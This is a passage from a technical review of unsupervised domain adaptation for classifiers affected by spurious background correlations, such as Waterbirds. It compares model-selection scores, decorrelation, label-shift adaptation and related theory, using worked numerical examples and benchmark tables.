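Other scores use only the model's output on the target. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the predictions are, and lower is better. *Information maximisation* also gives a better score when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Saito and colleagues' *soft neighbourhood density* (SND) is high when each target picture has many close neighbours in the model's output.

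All of these can be calculated for the numerical example except SND, which needs further choices. The table assumes unlimited data and exact weights.

| Rule | Source accuracy | Weighted by inputs (x, b) | Weighted by the model's features | Average entropy on the target | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of b | 95.0% | 80.3% | 95.0% | 0.29 bits | 50.0% |
| Sign of x + 1.47b | 96.0% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.39 bits | 65.6% |
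| Sign of x | 84.1% | 68.5% | 84.1% | 0.51 bits | 84.1% |

Every score ranks the best rule last. Importance weighting fails because it assumes that a picture with water is equally likely to show a waterbird in both domains, but the probability is 0.95 in the source and 0.5 in the target. Weighting by features does not help, since b alone has the same distribution in both domains and so keeps its full source accuracy. Reverse validation gives the same values as source accuracy if the second model recovers the first one's rule. Information maximisation ranks the rules in the same order as entropy, because all three rules predict the two classes equally often. A simpler heuristic in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (2019), the distance between the average source and target features, is zero for all three rules.

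A developer with several labelled source domains can leave one out, treat it as an unlabelled target during training, and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on its labels. This uses no labels from the real target. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) considers this fair but notes that the best settings for one domain may not suit another. In the numerical example, this method favours the sign of x over the sign of x + 1.47b only if background and class match in less than about 77% of the held-out domain's pictures. If the held-out domain were a third forest where they match as often as in the first two, the method would make the wrong choice.

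The developer can also use background labels to select a model, by measuring the covariance between features and background on held-out target inputs, discarding every model where it is clearly above zero, and choosing the remaining model with the highest source accuracy. In the example, this selects the sign of x. Like the penalty, this method assumes that class and background are unrelated in the target. With deep networks, the developer would also have to check for nonlinear dependence between features and background.

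### Results when methods are tuned without target labels

Musgrave and colleagues re-ran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 transfers between image domains, first tuning each algorithm with target labels to give it its best chance. Papers from 2021, which had mostly undertuned their baselines, had reported an average lead of 20.3 points over DANN on the Office-Home transfer where the lead was largest. In the re-run, the largest lead was 7.9 points over DANN and 5.3 points over a variant of DANN that aligns the network's final outputs.

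They then selected models without target labels, which reduced accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. On the transfer from plain to coloured handwritten digits, selection by information maximisation gave a model with 54.1% accuracy when one with 95.2% was available. Selection by SND gave models at chance level on all 11 transfers tested, even after they discarded models with low source accuracy. A network that gives every target picture the same output has the densest possible neighbourhoods, so it gets a high SND score. Saito and colleagues had warned of this and advised checking that the model still fits the source. In their own tests, SND came close to the best choice in 80% of cases.

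Lalou and colleagues compared 20 methods without deep feature learning on 51 transfers involving images, text, tables and brain signals. They measured how closely each score tracked target accuracy, with 1 meaning a perfect linear relationship:

| Score | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on target labels | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | 0.56 |
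| MixVal, which tests predictions on blends of target examples | 0.34 |
| SND, DEV and entropy | 0.06 or less |

Even for the two best label-free scores, a value near 1 could correspond to a target accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Some methods lost up to 10 points when tuned without target labels. On Office-31, a set of images of office objects, Deep CORAL reached 82% when its settings were chosen using target labels and 77% when they were chosen using MixVal, a label-free score. The model without adaptation also reached 77%. On a simulated shift, one method fell from 86% with target labels to 20% without them. These results still slightly overstate label-free performance, because Lalou and colleagues used average target accuracy to choose the label-free score for each method.

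Two recent studies cover medical images. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) let many candidate models vote on each target image and select the model that agrees most with the vote. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, from the same group, covers ten algorithms, 13 label-free scores and over 80,000 trained models. The table compares average target accuracy across the studies that report it in a comparable form. The averages for Musgrave and colleagues are calculated from their results for individual transfers.

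| Study | Choice to be made | Chosen with target labels | Chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues, 11 transfers | Algorithm and settings | 82.6% | 68.7% (information maximisation) |
| Ericsson and colleagues, 21 transfers | Settings only | 69.9% | 66.3% (match between predictions and clusters) |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7 medical transfers | Algorithm and settings | 90.8% | 81.5% (a version of DEV), 84.5% (voting) |
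| Xiong and colleagues, 11 medical transfers | Algorithm and settings | 84.5% | 78.2% (best score for each transfer) |

The last figure is optimistic because finding the best score for each transfer requires target labels. But the gap in the medical studies is partly luck. For brain scans, label-based selection means choosing the model that scores best out of 1,350 on about 100 scans, then reporting its score on those same scans. Luck can't explain the whole gap, because the largest gap in the 11 transfers, 10.6 points, was on a much larger set of chest X-rays.

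No score is reliable in every setting. On one pair of domains in the 11 medical transfers, the same score ranked one algorithm's models almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.88) and another's partly in reverse (−0.42). DEV was useless in *SKADA-Bench*, yet a version of it was the best single score in the voting study. By contrast, *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that its own metrics agree closely with target accuracy in most cases and find better settings than manual tuning for four popular methods. SND's record is a reason to wait for other groups to test these metrics.

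These benchmarks mostly involve changes of style, scanner or sensor. The numerical example suggests that label-free selection is harder when the problem is a background correlation, because models score higher when they use the cue the developer wants to remove. Voting has the same weakness. If most candidates rely on the background, the model that agrees with them most will too.

### Spending a few target labels openly

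A small labelled sample is often the most practical way to choose settings. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that 100 random target labels usually led to settings within 1% of the best choice. In the 11 medical transfers, labelling 25 brain scans, and 5% of the validation images for other tasks, raised average accuracy to 79.5%, slightly above the best label-free score for each transfer. With the fewest labels, 5 scans or 1% of the images, average accuracy was only 74.8%.

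*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* argues that a developer who has target labels should train on them rather than use them to choose between models, because training on them often gives better results. Musgrave and colleagues agree. This is surely right with thousands of labels, but 25 labels may be more useful for choosing between finished models, as they were when Lee and colleagues used a handful to choose between two classifiers. In either case, the method is no longer unsupervised, and the labelled images can't also be used to calculate the final score.

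### What a paper should disclose

*RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for changes in class proportions, offers a good model for reporting. It selects models without target labels, scores them on held-out target data, and puts the results of label-based stopping in an appendix. To let readers check the other routes as well, a paper should state:

- who or what produced each domain label, whether they could see the class, and how well the label alone predicts it;
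- how the target pictures were collected, including any filtering, cropping or balancing by class;
- how the researchers searched for duplicates and shared subjects, and how many they found;
- which settings they tried, how many models they compared, and the exact rule for choosing the final one;
- how many target class labels they used before the final scoring, and for what.

Such a list should also include how the target data were divided. Musgrave and colleagues split each target class 80/20, and Lalou and colleagues also split by class. Splitting by class requires target labels and ensures that the adapted and scored parts have nearly the same class proportions. The effect is probably small in large datasets, but a random split avoids it with no downside. Finally, the published code should include the selection step, because Musgrave and colleagues found the discrepancies there.

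## Under what assumptions does the method make a classifier more robust?

Keeping the test set's class labels out of training makes a score valid but doesn't improve the classifier. Decorrelation on target inputs improves a classifier only under certain conditions. A developer can check some of these conditions using only the inputs and background labels, but checking the others requires class labels that the developer doesn't have.

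| Condition | What happens without it | Can a developer check it without class labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Class and background are unrelated in the target | The penalty removes information about the bird | Only by assuming that birds look the same in source and target |
| The core feature has the same link to the class in source and target | The feature that remains gives wrong answers | In part |
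| Every group is present in the target | Class and background are correlated, or one of them never varies | Missing backgrounds yes, missing combinations no |
| There are enough target inputs | The penalty acts on chance correlations | Yes |
| The background labels are accurate | Some of the background stays, or some of the bird goes | Yes |
| Future data resemble the target | The accuracy doesn't carry over to new pictures | Only when the new pictures arrive |

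### What the conditions require

In the numerical example, the 84% accuracy of the sign of x depends on x being the class c plus noise with the same distribution in both domains. If the target camera doubles the standard deviation of the noise, accuracy falls to 69%. The developer can notice this change because the variance of x rises from 2 to 5. But if x were −c plus noise in the target domain, the pairs (x, b) would have the same distribution as before, and the sign of x would be right only 16% of the time. The developer cannot rule out this case with any amount of unlabelled data, but can rule it out by knowing that a pelican's bill looks the same in every forest.

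If the target contains only waterbirds on land, as in the version of Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, the background never varies. Its covariance with every feature is therefore already zero, and the penalty has no effect. If both classes and both backgrounds occur but one combination is missing, class and background can't be independent. For example, if the other three groups are equally common, the correlation between class and background is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which group is missing. Decorrelation can work even if both rare groups are missing from the source.

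A few hundred target pictures are plenty for two features, but chance correlations add up as the number of features grows. If d features are unrelated to the background, the sum of their squared correlations with it over m pictures averages about d/m. For 768 features, that is 1.9 with 400 pictures and 0.13 with 5,794. The number of pictures with the rarer background matters most. If only 20 of 400 pictures show water, the average of x over those 20 is typically off by 0.32. The developer can estimate a correlation separately on each half of the target inputs and compare the results to see how much of it is due to chance.

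Errors in the background tags do little harm if they are random, but can do a lot if they depend on the bird. A second person can estimate how common errors are by retagging a sample of pictures with the birds masked. Even accurate tags can miss the background feature that correlates with the type of bird. If people photographed most of the source waterbirds at dusk, a land-or-water tag won't stop the network from relying on the light.

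The unlabelled test pictures need to resemble future data only if the classifier will also be used on new pictures. Once the network ignores a background, a later change in that background's correlation with the class does no harm. New kinds of background are a greater risk, because a network that has learned to ignore the lakes and forests in the test pictures may still respond to the reeds in a marsh.

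### When class and background are correlated in the target

The hardest condition to meet outside a benchmark is that class and background are independent, because real waterbirds live near water. Suppose b equals c in 75% of the target pictures in the numerical example, so their correlation is 0.5. Decorrelation then overcorrects, as it does when a developer computes the penalty on source data, and the classifier predicts the sign of x − 0.5b. This rule is right for 69% of waterbirds on water, 93% of those on land and 75% of all target pictures.

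The unadapted source classifier, the sign of x + 1.47b, does better, with 82%. The core feature alone gives 84%. The best rule adds the background's true log-odds in the target, ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, to the 2x from the bird, which gives the sign of x + 0.55b and an accuracy of 87%. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation in the target | Decorrelation | Source classifier | Sign of x | Best use of both |
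|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 75% | 49% | 84% | 87% |
| 0 | 84% | 66% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 72% | 84% | 85% |
| 0.39 | 79% | 79% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 84% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 96% | 84% | 96% |

Decorrelation stops beating the source classifier when the correlation between class and background reaches about 0.39, meaning they match in roughly 70% of pictures. Small violations of the assumption that they are uncorrelated do little harm. At a correlation of 0.2, decorrelation scores one point lower than using the core feature alone and still beats the source classifier by more than ten points.

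In this example, decorrelation improves the worst group's accuracy at every correlation short of a perfect one, even where it lowers average accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5, the source classifier correctly classifies only 32% of waterbirds on land, while the decorrelated rule is 69% accurate on its worst group.

If the developer already had a feature x that recorded only the bird, they could measure the correlation between class and background by averaging x × b over the target pictures, which would give about 0.5. But a network's features may also record the background. A feature whose covariance with b is 0.5 could be x on a target with a correlation of 0.5, or x + 0.5b on a target with no correlation. The penalty should leave the first feature alone and change the second, but covariance with b can't distinguish them.

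### Adjusting predictions to the target's mix of groups

If class and background are correlated in the target, a classifier can do better by using the background correctly than by ignoring it. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) does this with *test-time label-shift adaptation*. The method assumes that pictures within each group, such as waterbirds on land, have the same distribution in source and target, and that only the proportions of the groups change. The background can therefore affect how a bird looks, as long as the effect is the same in both domains. The method requires background labels only for the source data.

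The method goes as follows:

1. Train a model on the source to predict class and background together, which means four groups for Waterbirds.
2. Calibrate its probabilities on held-out source data, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.
3. Estimate the proportions of the groups in the target from its unlabelled inputs.
4. Multiply the model's probability for each group by that group's target proportion, divide by its source proportion, and rescale the results to sum to 1.
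5. Add up the probabilities over backgrounds to get the probability of each class.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule:

P_target(class, background | picture) ∝ P_source(class, background | picture) × P_target(class, background) / P_source(class, background).

In the numerical example, the source model's log-odds for a waterbird are 2x + 2.94b. Dividing by the source proportions removes 2.94b, and multiplying by the target proportions adds 1.10b. The result, 2x + 1.10b, is the best rule for the target and has 87% accuracy.

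For step 3, Sun and colleagues use expectation–maximisation. It computes each target picture's group probabilities from the current estimate of the proportions, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats. In the example, the estimated share of pictures with b = c starts at the source value of 95%, falls to 88% after one round and 83% after two, and eventually settles at the true 75%. A developer considering decorrelation can use the same estimate to check whether class and background are related in the target. This check relies on the assumption that each group looks the same in both domains.

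The estimate of the correlation doesn't have to be precise. With 64 target pictures, even a simple average of x × b is typically off by about 0.17. If the developer estimates the correlation as 0.33 or 0.67 instead of 0.5, accuracy is still about 87%.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits and on chest X-rays, where the class was fluid around the lungs and the nuisance was the patient's sex. They trained on data with a strong correlation between class and nuisance, then tested on 21 targets ranging from perfect positive to perfect negative correlation. The ordinary model got steadily worse as the target correlation moved further from the one in training. Models designed to ignore the nuisance performed about equally well on all targets. The adapted model did best at both extremes and matched the invariant models in the middle, where there was no correlation to exploit. Estimating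 the proportions from 512 digits worked better than estimating them from 64.

They also measured average accuracy on four standard benchmarks. The middle column shows a model trained on equally many examples from each group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal-sized groups | Adapted to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour in portraits | 95.9% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
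| MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 82.7% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 88.0% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, the group proportions hardly change between source and target, so there is little to adapt to. On CivilComments, the most common group becomes even more common, which favours ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the test backgrounds are unrelated to the class, so the adapted model can't gain by using them. Its lead over the model trained on equal-sized groups probably comes from matching the test set's 78% share of landbirds and from training on all the pictures. All the models were tuned on labelled validation data, which a developer with an unlabelled target might not have.

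Sun and colleagues consider the stable-groups assumption the method's central weakness. A new camera that changes how every picture looks would violate it. Adding more labelled factors, such as the camera or the time of day, makes the assumption more plausible but requires more data and labels. In a preliminary experiment, though, they got good worst-group results with up to 90% of the source's background labels missing. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* develops a later method for cases where the mix of class and background changes. The paper also applies its method to Waterbirds, combining the 6,993 validation and test pictures into one target.

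### Pseudo-labels from stable features

A developer does not need background labels if they already have a classifier that relies only on the bird. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use pseudo-labels from such a classifier to learn how the background relates to the label in the target data. Unlike in ordinary self-training, these pseudo-labels are based only on the bird.

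Eastwood and colleagues make three assumptions, which in the numerical example concern x and b:

- The feature x is *stable*: a given value of x indicates a waterbird with the same probability in every domain.
- The features x and b are *complementary*: within each class, they are independent of each other.
- The feature x is *informative*: it predicts the class in the target at least slightly better than chance.

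The pseudo-labels are random draws. If x indicates a waterbird with probability 70%, the pseudo-label is "waterbird" 70% of the time. Let a_W and a_L be the shares of true waterbirds and true landbirds that get the right pseudo-label. The developer can estimate both without target labels, because a calibrated classifier's probabilities show how often it is wrong. Let q(b) be the share of "waterbird" pseudo-labels among target pictures with background b. Because x and b are complementary, pseudo-labels are equally accurate on water and on land, so

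q(b) = a_W P(waterbird | b) + (1 − a_L)(1 − P(waterbird | b)).

Solving for the unknown probability gives the correction

P(waterbird | b) = (q(b) + a_L − 1) / (a_L + a_W − 1).

The denominator is positive whenever x is informative. The two sources of evidence then combine as log-odds:

log-odds(waterbird | x, b) = log-odds(waterbird | x) + log-odds(waterbird | b) − log-odds(waterbird).

The last term keeps the formula from counting the overall share of waterbirds twice. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the pseudo-labels are right for 77.5% of each class, and 63.8% of the pictures with water get the pseudo-label "waterbird". The correction gives (0.638 + 0.775 − 1)/0.55 = 0.75, the true share of waterbirds among these pictures. Adding the log-odds of 0.75 to 2x gives 2x + 1.10b for pictures with water, so this method also gives the best rule.

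The developer has to train the background classifier on the pseudo-labels separately. If the developer trained the combined prediction on them instead, x would already account for the pseudo-labels and the background would contribute nothing. But if the class depended only on whether two independent coin flips matched, separate training would learn nothing from either flip, because neither alone would predict the class.

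Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the combined classifier approaches the best possible one as the number of unlabelled target inputs grows. This holds even when the stable feature is weak, though more inputs are then needed. They tested the method on artificial data, on coloured digits where the correlation between colour and label reverses in the target, and on PACS, a set of object pictures in four styles.

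| Target | Ordinary training | Stable features only | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Coloured digits | 27.9% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, paintings | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| PACS, cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

The best possible accuracy on the artificial data is 90%, and a model trained on labelled target digits reached 89.9%, so adaptation recovered almost all the accuracy that colour could add. The PACS gains are only two to three points, and results varied between runs by up to about two points. On tumour images from a new hospital, all the methods performed similarly when properly tuned. The method also reached 88.6% on a second artificial dataset where the features were not complementary, so its assumptions may be stricter than necessary.

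The main obstacle is getting the stable classifier. Eastwood and colleagues use several labelled source domains in which the spurious correlation has different strengths, and look for features whose best classifier is the same in all of them. Waterbirds has only one source domain, so this approach isn't available there. Decorrelation can't supply the stable classifier either when background and bird type are correlated in the target, since it produces the sign of x − 0.5b instead of the sign of x. Stability also fails if class proportions change. When waterbirds make up only 20% of the target, a bird with x = 0 has a 20% chance of being a waterbird instead of 50%, even though every bird looks the same as before. Test-time label-shift adaptation handles that case.

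Both methods fit the correlation between background and label at one target site, so their advantage can disappear when the ecologist moves the cameras. The sign of x + 0.55b is 87% accurate where that correlation is 0.5, but 81% where it is 0 and 74% where it is −0.5. The sign of x is 84% accurate in all three cases, whereas the developer has to adapt the other classifier again for each new site. There can also be legal or ethical objections to using an attribute such as a patient's sex, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

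### A source that lacks one group

Test-time label-shift adaptation divides by each group's proportion in the source, which is impossible if a group never occurs there. Methods that rebalance the source have the same problem. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests Group DRO, which trains a model on whichever group has the highest loss. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

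*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* shows that a single group missing from the source can be recovered from the target inputs. In its main example, the source has no waterbirds on water, so a model trained on it learns that a water background always means a landbird. The target contains all four combinations of bird type and background. Both domains have background labels, and the pictures within each group have the same distribution in the source and the target.

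On land, the source has examples of both classes. The method finds the mixture of source waterbirds and source landbirds that best matches the target's land pictures, then reweights the source predictions accordingly. On water, it compares target pictures with source landbirds. Let r(x) be how common a feature value x is among the source's water pictures, divided by how common it is among the target's. Every source bird on water is a landbird, so Bayes' rule gives

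P(landbird | x, water) = r(x) × share of landbirds among the target's water pictures.

A classifier trained to tell source water pictures from target water pictures provides r(x). The share of landbirds is still unknown, and finding it requires an *anchor set*, a range of feature values that some landbirds on water have but no waterbirds on water do. Every target picture in that range shows a landbird, so the probability of a landbird is 1 and the share is 1/r(x).

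In the numerical example, suppose that half of the target's water pictures show landbirds. The bell curves for the two classes overlap everywhere, so no exact anchor set exists. But if the classes were balanced, waterbirds would be only 0.25% as common as landbirds at x = −3. There r(x) is 1.995, and the estimated share is 50.1%, which is close enough to the true 50%. In practice, few pictures have such extreme values, so the estimate of r(x) would be noisy.

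The paper tests this by dividing all 11,788 Waterbirds pictures between source and target, with all pictures of waterbirds on water in the target. Unless one of the two land groups was very rare, the method usually beat the two incorrect baselines. This was especially true when the source contained 70% of the landbirds on water, which were its only pictures with a water background.

These targets would also break the independence condition for decorrelation. If the source gets 70% of the landbirds on water and half of each land group, the correlation between class and background in the remaining target pictures is about 0.58. The recovery method can handle this because it estimates the group proportions, but it needs more assumptions as the number of classes grows. With three kinds of bird, two backgrounds and one missing group, it needs three anchor assumptions instead of one. It does not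 cover backgrounds that appear only in the target, such as sky.

### What unlabelled target inputs can't guarantee

Every method so far relies on an assumption that the developer can't fully check. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They consider three common ones:

- *Similar inputs*: the classifiers in the chosen family can barely tell the source and target inputs apart.
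- *A good common rule*: some classifier in the family has low error in both domains.
- *Covariate shift*: any given input has the same class probabilities in both domains.

Learning can succeed if the source and target inputs are similar and a single rule works well on both, as the bound on target error implies. Assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. For any algorithm and any amount of source and target data, there is a problem that satisfies covariate shift and only one of those conditions, where the algorithm has an error of at least 50% with probability at least ½.

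The proof for similar inputs uses closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target. A classifier that splits the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two sets, because the points alternate. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no point belongs to both domains. The target points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the algorithm receives the same data either way. Whatever it predicts, its error rates under the two labellings sum to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The reversed feature in the numerical bird example, x = −c plus noise, relies on the same idea.

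Ben-David and colleagues also show how a sensible use of target inputs can backfire. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1, except in a stretch near the right end where it is 0, followed by a final stretch, half as long, where it is 1 again. All the target inputs lie in this final stretch. The classifier predicts 1 to the left of some threshold and 0 to the right of it. Ordinary training puts the threshold before the stretch of zeros, so the classifier predicts 0 for every target input. If training gives more weight to source inputs that resemble the target inputs, the classifier predicts 1 for every target input instead. With the same unlabelled data, this reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

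Decorrelation can still work. The theorems apply when nothing else connects the two domains, but the independence of class and background in the target does connect them. The data can't establish that independence, so the developer has to justify assuming it from knowledge of how the pictures came about.

Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that unlabelled target inputs can be useful. Even under covariate shift and strong additional assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample can stay as small as in ordinary learning.

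Adapting a classifier to one target also doesn't guarantee that it will do well on others. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that if a set of features helps on one target beyond the source, there are infinitely many other targets on which it does worse than features that never vary. Those other targets can have any labels on inputs that the source never contained, so many of them are unrealistic. Still, a developer who claims a classifier is robust has to specify which changes it is robust to.

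### When inputs alone carry information about the class

Whether unlabelled inputs can help at all may depend on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguish these two cases. They assume that the process turning causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs. For example, the cellular machinery that splices genetic messages may work in much the same way in different species, even though their DNA sequences differ.

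If the input causes the answer, as when a program predicts splicing from a DNA sequence, extra unlabelled inputs from the same distribution can't improve the prediction rule. They show only which inputs are common, which by assumption gives no information about how inputs produce answers. If the answer causes the input, unlabelled inputs can help. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so images of the same digit tend to form a cluster, and the gaps between clusters suggest where the classes divide.

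Bird photographs belong to the second case, because a bird's species determines what it looks like. In the numerical example, x comes from a mixture of two bell curves centred on +1 and −1, and a developer who knows this can locate the boundary at 0 from unlabelled values alone. Suppose instead that x came from a single bell curve and that whether x exceeded a threshold determined the class. The distribution of x would then be the same for every threshold, so unlabelled values would not help to find the right one.

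Schölkopf and colleagues looked for this pattern in published results. In a comparison of regression methods, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where the answer caused at least some of the inputs (p = 0.016, the lowest value the test can give for seven datasets). It didn't significantly reduce the error on nine datasets where the inputs caused the answer (p = 0.65). Two comparisons of classification methods gave similar results, but one included only one dataset where the inputs caused the answer and the other only three. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and the lack of a significant improvement on nine datasets doesn't show that there was no effect.

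They also allow for two exceptions. Methods that use the actual test inputs might improve predictions whether the inputs cause the answer or the answer causes the inputs. And when the input distribution changes, target inputs can be useful even if they cause the answer, because a simple rule fitted where source data are plentiful may fit poorly where the target data lie.

The causal argument explains why unlabelled bird pictures can contain information about the species, but not how to separate it from information about the scenery. Schölkopf and colleagues expect that unlabelled inputs may also help when the input and the answer share a hidden common cause. The background and the species share one when both depend on where the photographer stood. The clusters in the pictures may therefore correspond to lakes and forests instead of waterbirds and landbirds.

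## What have experiments found?

The main recent experiments on spurious correlations use unlabelled target inputs without background labels, so they don't test the covariance penalty. Experiments on Waterbirds, portraits, coloured digits and dogs in changed scenery directly test whether a classifier stops relying on a misleading cue. Benchmarks of hospital slides, satellite images and camera-trap photographs give only indirect evidence of this, because staining, lighting, class proportions and backgrounds can all change at once.

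### One group as the target

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, by Kim, Jo and colleagues, reports one of the hardest tests. Each dataset has four groups, with three used as the labelled source and the fourth as the target.

- On Waterbirds, the source has 4,739 pictures. The target is waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabelled pictures for training and 642 others for scoring.
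- On CelebA, the class is blond or other hair and the misleading attribute is gender. The source has 161,383 portraits, and the target provides 1,387 unlabelled portraits of blond men.
- On coloured digits, the class is 0 or 1 and the misleading attribute is red or green. The source has 26,002 images, and the target provides 2,998 unlabelled green 0s.

Their method trains a classifier for the worst case among several plausible labellings of the target:

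1. Train an ordinary network on the source and keep its feature extractor φ fixed.
2. Draw ten random samples from the source, each a fifth of its size, and fit a simple classifier to each. The samples contain the groups in slightly different proportions, so the ten classifiers differ a little in how they use the background.
3. For each target picture, average the ten classifiers' class probabilities and use the result as a pseudo-label.
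4. Change the weights in that average, and move the picture's features a short distance, in whichever way raises the final classifier's loss most.
5. Adjust the final classifier to lower this worst-case loss, then repeat from step 3.

With m target pictures tⱼ, the final classifier h minimises

max over β of (1/m) Σⱼ max over z of ℓ(h(z), Σₖ βₖpₖ(tⱼ)),

where pₖ(tⱼ) is the list of class probabilities from the k-th classifier and βₖ is its weight. The features z must stay within a distance ε₁ of φ(tⱼ), and the weights β within a distance ε₂ of equal weights.

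For a single picture with fixed features and unrestricted weights, the best answer is the mixture of the ten classifiers' predictions that is closest to 50%. If their "waterbird" probabilities range from 30% to 70%, the final classifier should answer 50%. If they range from 5% to 40%, it should answer 40%. Worst-case training therefore makes a wrong "landbird" answer less confident without turning it into "waterbird". But the final classifier has to fit all the target pictures at once, so pictures that clearly show waterbirds can change its answers on the others.

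| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| MMD with several kernels | 45.1% | 27.7% | 2.8% |
| ICON | 54.2% | 31.1% | 4.4% |
| Group DRO on the source, with group labels | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Robust method | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Robust method, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
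| Group DRO, also trained on target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

On CelebA, all nine existing methods that used unlabelled target inputs did worse than training on the source alone. DANN's drop on Waterbirds fits the theory that alignment is harmful when class proportions differ, since waterbirds are 22% of the source but all of the target. ICON is also poorly suited to this target, because it splits the images into two clusters when they all belong to one class.

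Kim and colleagues tuned every method on ten labelled target pictures per class, except in the row marked otherwise. Without those labels, the robust method lost 4 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA. It still beat the existing methods that used target labels for tuning but not for training.

These scores are seriously limited because a target made of one group contains only one class. A classifier that called every picture a waterbird would score 100%, so 87.3% doesn't show that the robust classifier can tell waterbirds from landbirds in the target. The set-up could even make this more likely, because the final classifier trains only on pictures of waterbirds and tuning on labelled waterbirds favours settings that predict "waterbird" more often. Accuracy on landbirds after adaptation would show whether this happened, but the comparison reports only target accuracy.

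A simpler explanation for the failure on coloured digits is that the ten classifiers probably agree on the wrong answer. Every green digit in the source data is a 1, and a model trained on that data gets only 0.9% of green 0s right. A weighted average of the classifiers' predictions cannot rate "0" as more likely than the most favourable single classifier does.

Kim and colleagues also tested targets that contain all ten digits. A network trained on photographed house numbers had 59.6% accuracy on handwritten digits. With ten unlabelled target images per digit, the robust method reached 87.0%, compared with 66.8% for the best existing method. The robust method can therefore distinguish classes in a new domain, but this test changed the style of the images and did not include a misleading link between background and class.

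### Dogs in changed scenery

Spawrious is a more direct test of backgrounds, and its classes are four dog breeds pictured in settings such as desert, jungle and snow. Its six versions differ in difficulty. *Variance-reduced Domain Adaptation using Paired Sampling* (Napoli, 2026) compared alignment methods on Spawrious and chose their settings using only source labels.

Napoli's paper mainly addresses the noise that arises because training estimates the distance between source and target features from small batches, whose averages can differ a lot from those of the full datasets. The proposed method pairs each source picture with a target picture so that the difference between their features is close to the difference between the two overall averages. It then groups two pairs whose remaining errors cancel, and always puts all four pictures in the same batch. An earlier method, ORDERED, swaps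 pictures between batches to reduce the same noise, but takes longer.

| Spawrious version | Source only | DANN | CORAL | MMD | MMD with four-picture sampling | MMD with ORDERED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 68.6% | 91.4% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| One-to-one, medium | 62.6% | 57.1% | 58.4% | 61.9% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| One-to-one, hard | 62.1% | 71.1% | 64.1% | 65.5% | 77.4% | 85.1% |
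| Many-to-many, easy | 70.2% | 91.1% | 78.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 45.0% | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.3% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 43.0% | 39.8% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 67.5% | 62.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 73.7% | 76.1% |

On average, alignment can help considerably when the background changes, but it is not dependable. On the medium one-to-one version, none of the 22 alternatives tested beat source-only training by more than 0.3 points. Results also varied widely between repeats, with a standard error of 13 points for four-picture sampling on the hardest version.

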